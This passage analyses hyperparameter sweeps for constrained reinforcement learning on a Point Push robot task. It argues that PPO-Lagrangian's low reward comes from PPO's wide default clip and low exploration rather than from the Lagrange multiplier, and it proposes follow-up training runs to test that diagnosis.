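These two results don't yet rule out a real conflict between reward and safety. Suppose a robot standing still on clear ground has no cost and earns nothing. Running PPO's policy in 11% of episodes (25/227.7) and standing still in the rest would meet the limit but earn only 7.1. PPO-Lagrangian did much better, so a researcher with only these results might reasonably conclude that the limit makes Point Push a low-reward task.

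In the same results from Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 at a cost of 24.4, so a policy can obey the limit and still get almost exactly the reward PPO got without one. PPO-Lagrangian reached only 41% of that reward, and the limit alone does not explain the shortfall.

### The multiplier did its job

By Bista's table, the next causes to check would be an oversized multiplier and a pessimistic cost critic. Tomilin and colleagues' settings sweeps make the multiplier an unlikely cause. They changed one setting at a time, with three seeds per value. The sweeps in the first five rows of the table ran for 300 million steps, and those in the last row ran for 500 million.

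| Setting | Values tried | PPO-Lagrangian's reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.3 (default), 0.2, 0.1 | 25.3, 74.7, 81.2 | 24.6, 25.1, 24.9 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0, 0.005 (default), 0.02 | 4.7, 25.3, 70.1 | 24.6, 24.6, 25.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0005 (default), 0.001 | 10.1, 25.3, 51.4 | 24.7, 24.6, 25.1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95, 0.99 (default), 0.995 | 33.8, 25.3, 14.7 | 25.1, 24.6, 25.1 |
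| Second factor in advantage estimates | 0.9, 0.95 (default), 0.99 | 19.9, 25.3, 21.3 | 24.8, 24.6, 25.0 |
| Multiplier step size | 3 (default), 10, 30 | 32.1, 39.4, 23.7 | 25.2, 25.1, 24.9 |

In the first five rows, reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, while cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. The multiplier held the cost at the limit whether or not the robot had learned to push the block.

The costs also show that these agents weren't too cautious. The agent that earned 4.7 spent as many steps in hazards as the one that earned 81.2, or went as deep into them, since hazard costs on this task can depend on depth. It used its whole cost allowance and earned almost no reward. With a smaller penalty, it could have entered hazards more often, but it still wouldn't have learned to push.

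Changing how the multiplier λ is updated made a modest difference. As its step size increased tenfold, reward varied between 23.7 and 39.4 with no consistent trend. PPOPID, which sets λ with a different controller, reached a reward of only 17.2 in the main results.

The cost of 17.6 in the main results still needs an explanation, because the same settings and training length gave 25.2 in the last row of the table. The main results average ten seeds, so a few robots that barely moved could explain the gap. If seven seeds had ended with a cost of 25 and three with a cost of zero, the mean would be 17.5. Bista's code flags results as brittle when the standard deviation across seeds exceeds 30% of the mean, and on Point Push the average confidence interval with ten seeds implies more than 40%. Plotting each seed separately would show whether this happened, without any new training.

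### Smaller changes and more randomness

The clip setting had the largest effect of any change from the defaults. With a clip of 0.3, an update gains nothing further by making a promising action more than 1.3 times as likely as before. With a clip of 0.1, that threshold is 1.1 times. The increases compound across updates, so an action that starts at 5% and reaches the threshold in ten updates in a row ends at about 69% with the wider clip and 13% with the narrower one. If the action only looked good because of a few lucky episodes, the wider clip leaves much less time for later episodes to correct the mistake.

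Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, and most of the gain came from lowering it to 0.2. Raising the entropy coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 raised reward to 70.1. The cost stayed at about 25 in both cases, and neither change involved the multiplier, the cost critic or the limit.

The narrower clip also helped the other methods built on PPO's clipped update, raising PPOPID's reward from 31.4 to 81.4 and P3O's from 34.0 to 82.1. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O enforce the limit differently, so a fault in one method's constraint handling can't easily explain why all three improved by about 50 points. All three had the same default clip of 0.3, which comes from Brax, a simulation library whose developers had tuned its settings for robot walking and running tasks without constraints.

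PPO itself probably underperformed too. All three constrained methods with a clip of 0.1 earned more than the 64.5 that PPO earned with a clip of 0.3 and no constraint. Unless the difference is due to chance, PPO fell at least 17 points short of the attainable reward. The best explanation for the low reward is therefore that the underlying learner changed its policy too much per update and explored too little. The constraint handling worked, and it gave good results once the learner improved.

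The constraint did contribute in one sense. With the same clip of 0.3, PPO earned 64.5 without it and PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6 with it, so a clip that was tolerable for the ordinary task became damaging once the agent also had to avoid hazards. One possible reason is that errors in the cost critic add to those in the reward critic, and a narrow clip limits the damage from both. The sweeps are stronger evidence against the multiplier being the cause than against the cost critic being the cause.

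### Are update size and exploration separate causes?

The learning rate results complicate the diagnosis of "too much change per update". Cutting the learning rate to a fifth of the default lowered PPO-Lagrangian's reward to 10.1, and doubling it raised reward to 51.4. However, the clip limits how far a batch of data can usefully push each action's probability, while the learning rate sets how fast the network changes. An agent with a very low learning rate may not have learned much in 300 million steps.

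FOCOPS uses a coefficient instead of a clip to keep each new policy close to the last. Raising that coefficient from 0.5 to 5 cut its reward on Point Push from 71.2 to 36.0, and a larger entropy coefficient also lowered its reward. Smaller updates and more exploration therefore help the PPO-based methods on this task, but they are not general remedies. Even for those methods, the gain depends on the task. On Point Goal, the narrower clip raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward only from 33.9 to 37.2.

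It is also unclear whether the clip worked by preserving exploration. In *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021), Farsang and Szegletes start with a wide clip, which they expect to increase exploration, and narrow it later. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that a fixed clip favours actions that are already common. With a clip of 0.3, an action with a probability of 50% can gain 15 percentage points in an update, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.3. A clip of 0.1 cuts both gains to a third. This slows the rise in probability of bad actions, but also of good actions that the agent has rarely tried.

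Research on language models links clipping to entropy more directly. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that clipping can make entropy either collapse or explode. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the lower clip bound raises entropy and the upper bound reduces it. The single clip setting in CRAX moves both bounds, so these findings don't predict the net effect on a robot. But they suggest that the clip and entropy sweeps on Point Push may both have changed entropy.

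### What remains unproved, and the runs that would settle it

The sweeps used three seeds, and Point Push is one of the tasks where three seeds gave a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gains from the narrower clip, which were between 48 and 56 points in three methods. Tomilin and colleagues report three separate averages for each method's default settings on this task, with different numbers of seeds and training steps. For PPO-Lagrangian they are 25.3, 26.6 and 32.1, and for each of the four methods in the clip and entropy sweeps they differ by at most about 14 points. But 81.2 is the best of eleven settings, so a repeat would probably come out somewhat lower.

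With the narrower clip, PPO-Lagrangian earned three times as much reward in 300 million steps as the default version did in 500 million, so a lack of training can't explain the default's low reward. But the shorter runs don't show whether the gain would last to 500 million steps, and PPO-Lagrangian's reward of 81.2 is hard to compare with the 64.3 that FOCOPS earned in the longer runs. In the 300-million-step sweep, FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its default settings.

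The two settings were changed separately, so their combined effect is unknown. The narrower clip added 55.9 to PPO-Lagrangian's reward, and the larger entropy coefficient added 44.8. Using both would give a reward of about 126 if the gains were independent, but closer to 81 if both changes corrected the same fault.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) varies the cost limit and the multiplier's step size together for its multiplier baseline, also with three seeds. It then picks the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. This is a fair way to tune the constraint, but on Point Push, a search limited to the multiplier's step size would have stopped at a reward of 39.4 and missed the much larger gain from the clip.

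The reward gap between PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS is largest at the harder levels, where the target moves. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 10.9 at Level 2 and 5.8 at Level 3, with costs just under 25. FOCOPS reached 40.5 and 40.8 within the same cost limit, so good feasible policies exist at these levels too. The pattern looks the same as at Level 1, but Tomilin and colleagues did not sweep settings at Levels 2 and 3. The robot also has to predict where a moving target will be, and a narrower clip may not help with that.

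Each of the following runs would use ten seeds and 500 million steps.

| Open question | New runs | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Was the gain luck, or temporary? | PPO-Lagrangian at Level 1 with a clip of 0.1, then with an entropy coefficient of 0.02 | A reward near 27 would mean that the sweep misled |
| Do the two changes correct the same fault? | Both changes together, with the policy's entropy logged | A reward well above 81 would point to separate faults |
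| Does the fault exist without the constraint? | Unconstrained PPO with a clip of 0.1 | A reward that stays near 65 would make the cost critic a suspect |
| Does the diagnosis hold at harder levels? | PPO-Lagrangian with a clip of 0.1 at Levels 2 and 3 | A reward near 40 would suggest the same fault |

If the combined changes gave a reward of about 81, the result would be ambiguous, because 81 might also be close to the most any policy can earn. Another run could then keep the clip at 0.1 and lower the entropy coefficient until the policy became predictable as quickly as it did with the default settings. A fall in reward to about 25 would mean the narrower clip had helped by keeping the agent exploring, while a reward that stayed high would mean the smaller updates had helped in some other way.

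The table lists 60 new training runs in total. If each takes 13 minutes, as PPO did on Reacher Reach, they would take one graphics processor 13 hours or somewhat longer. The unconstrained PPO runs should come first because they take only about two hours and test the weakest step in the diagnosis, the claim that the fault lies in the ordinary learner.
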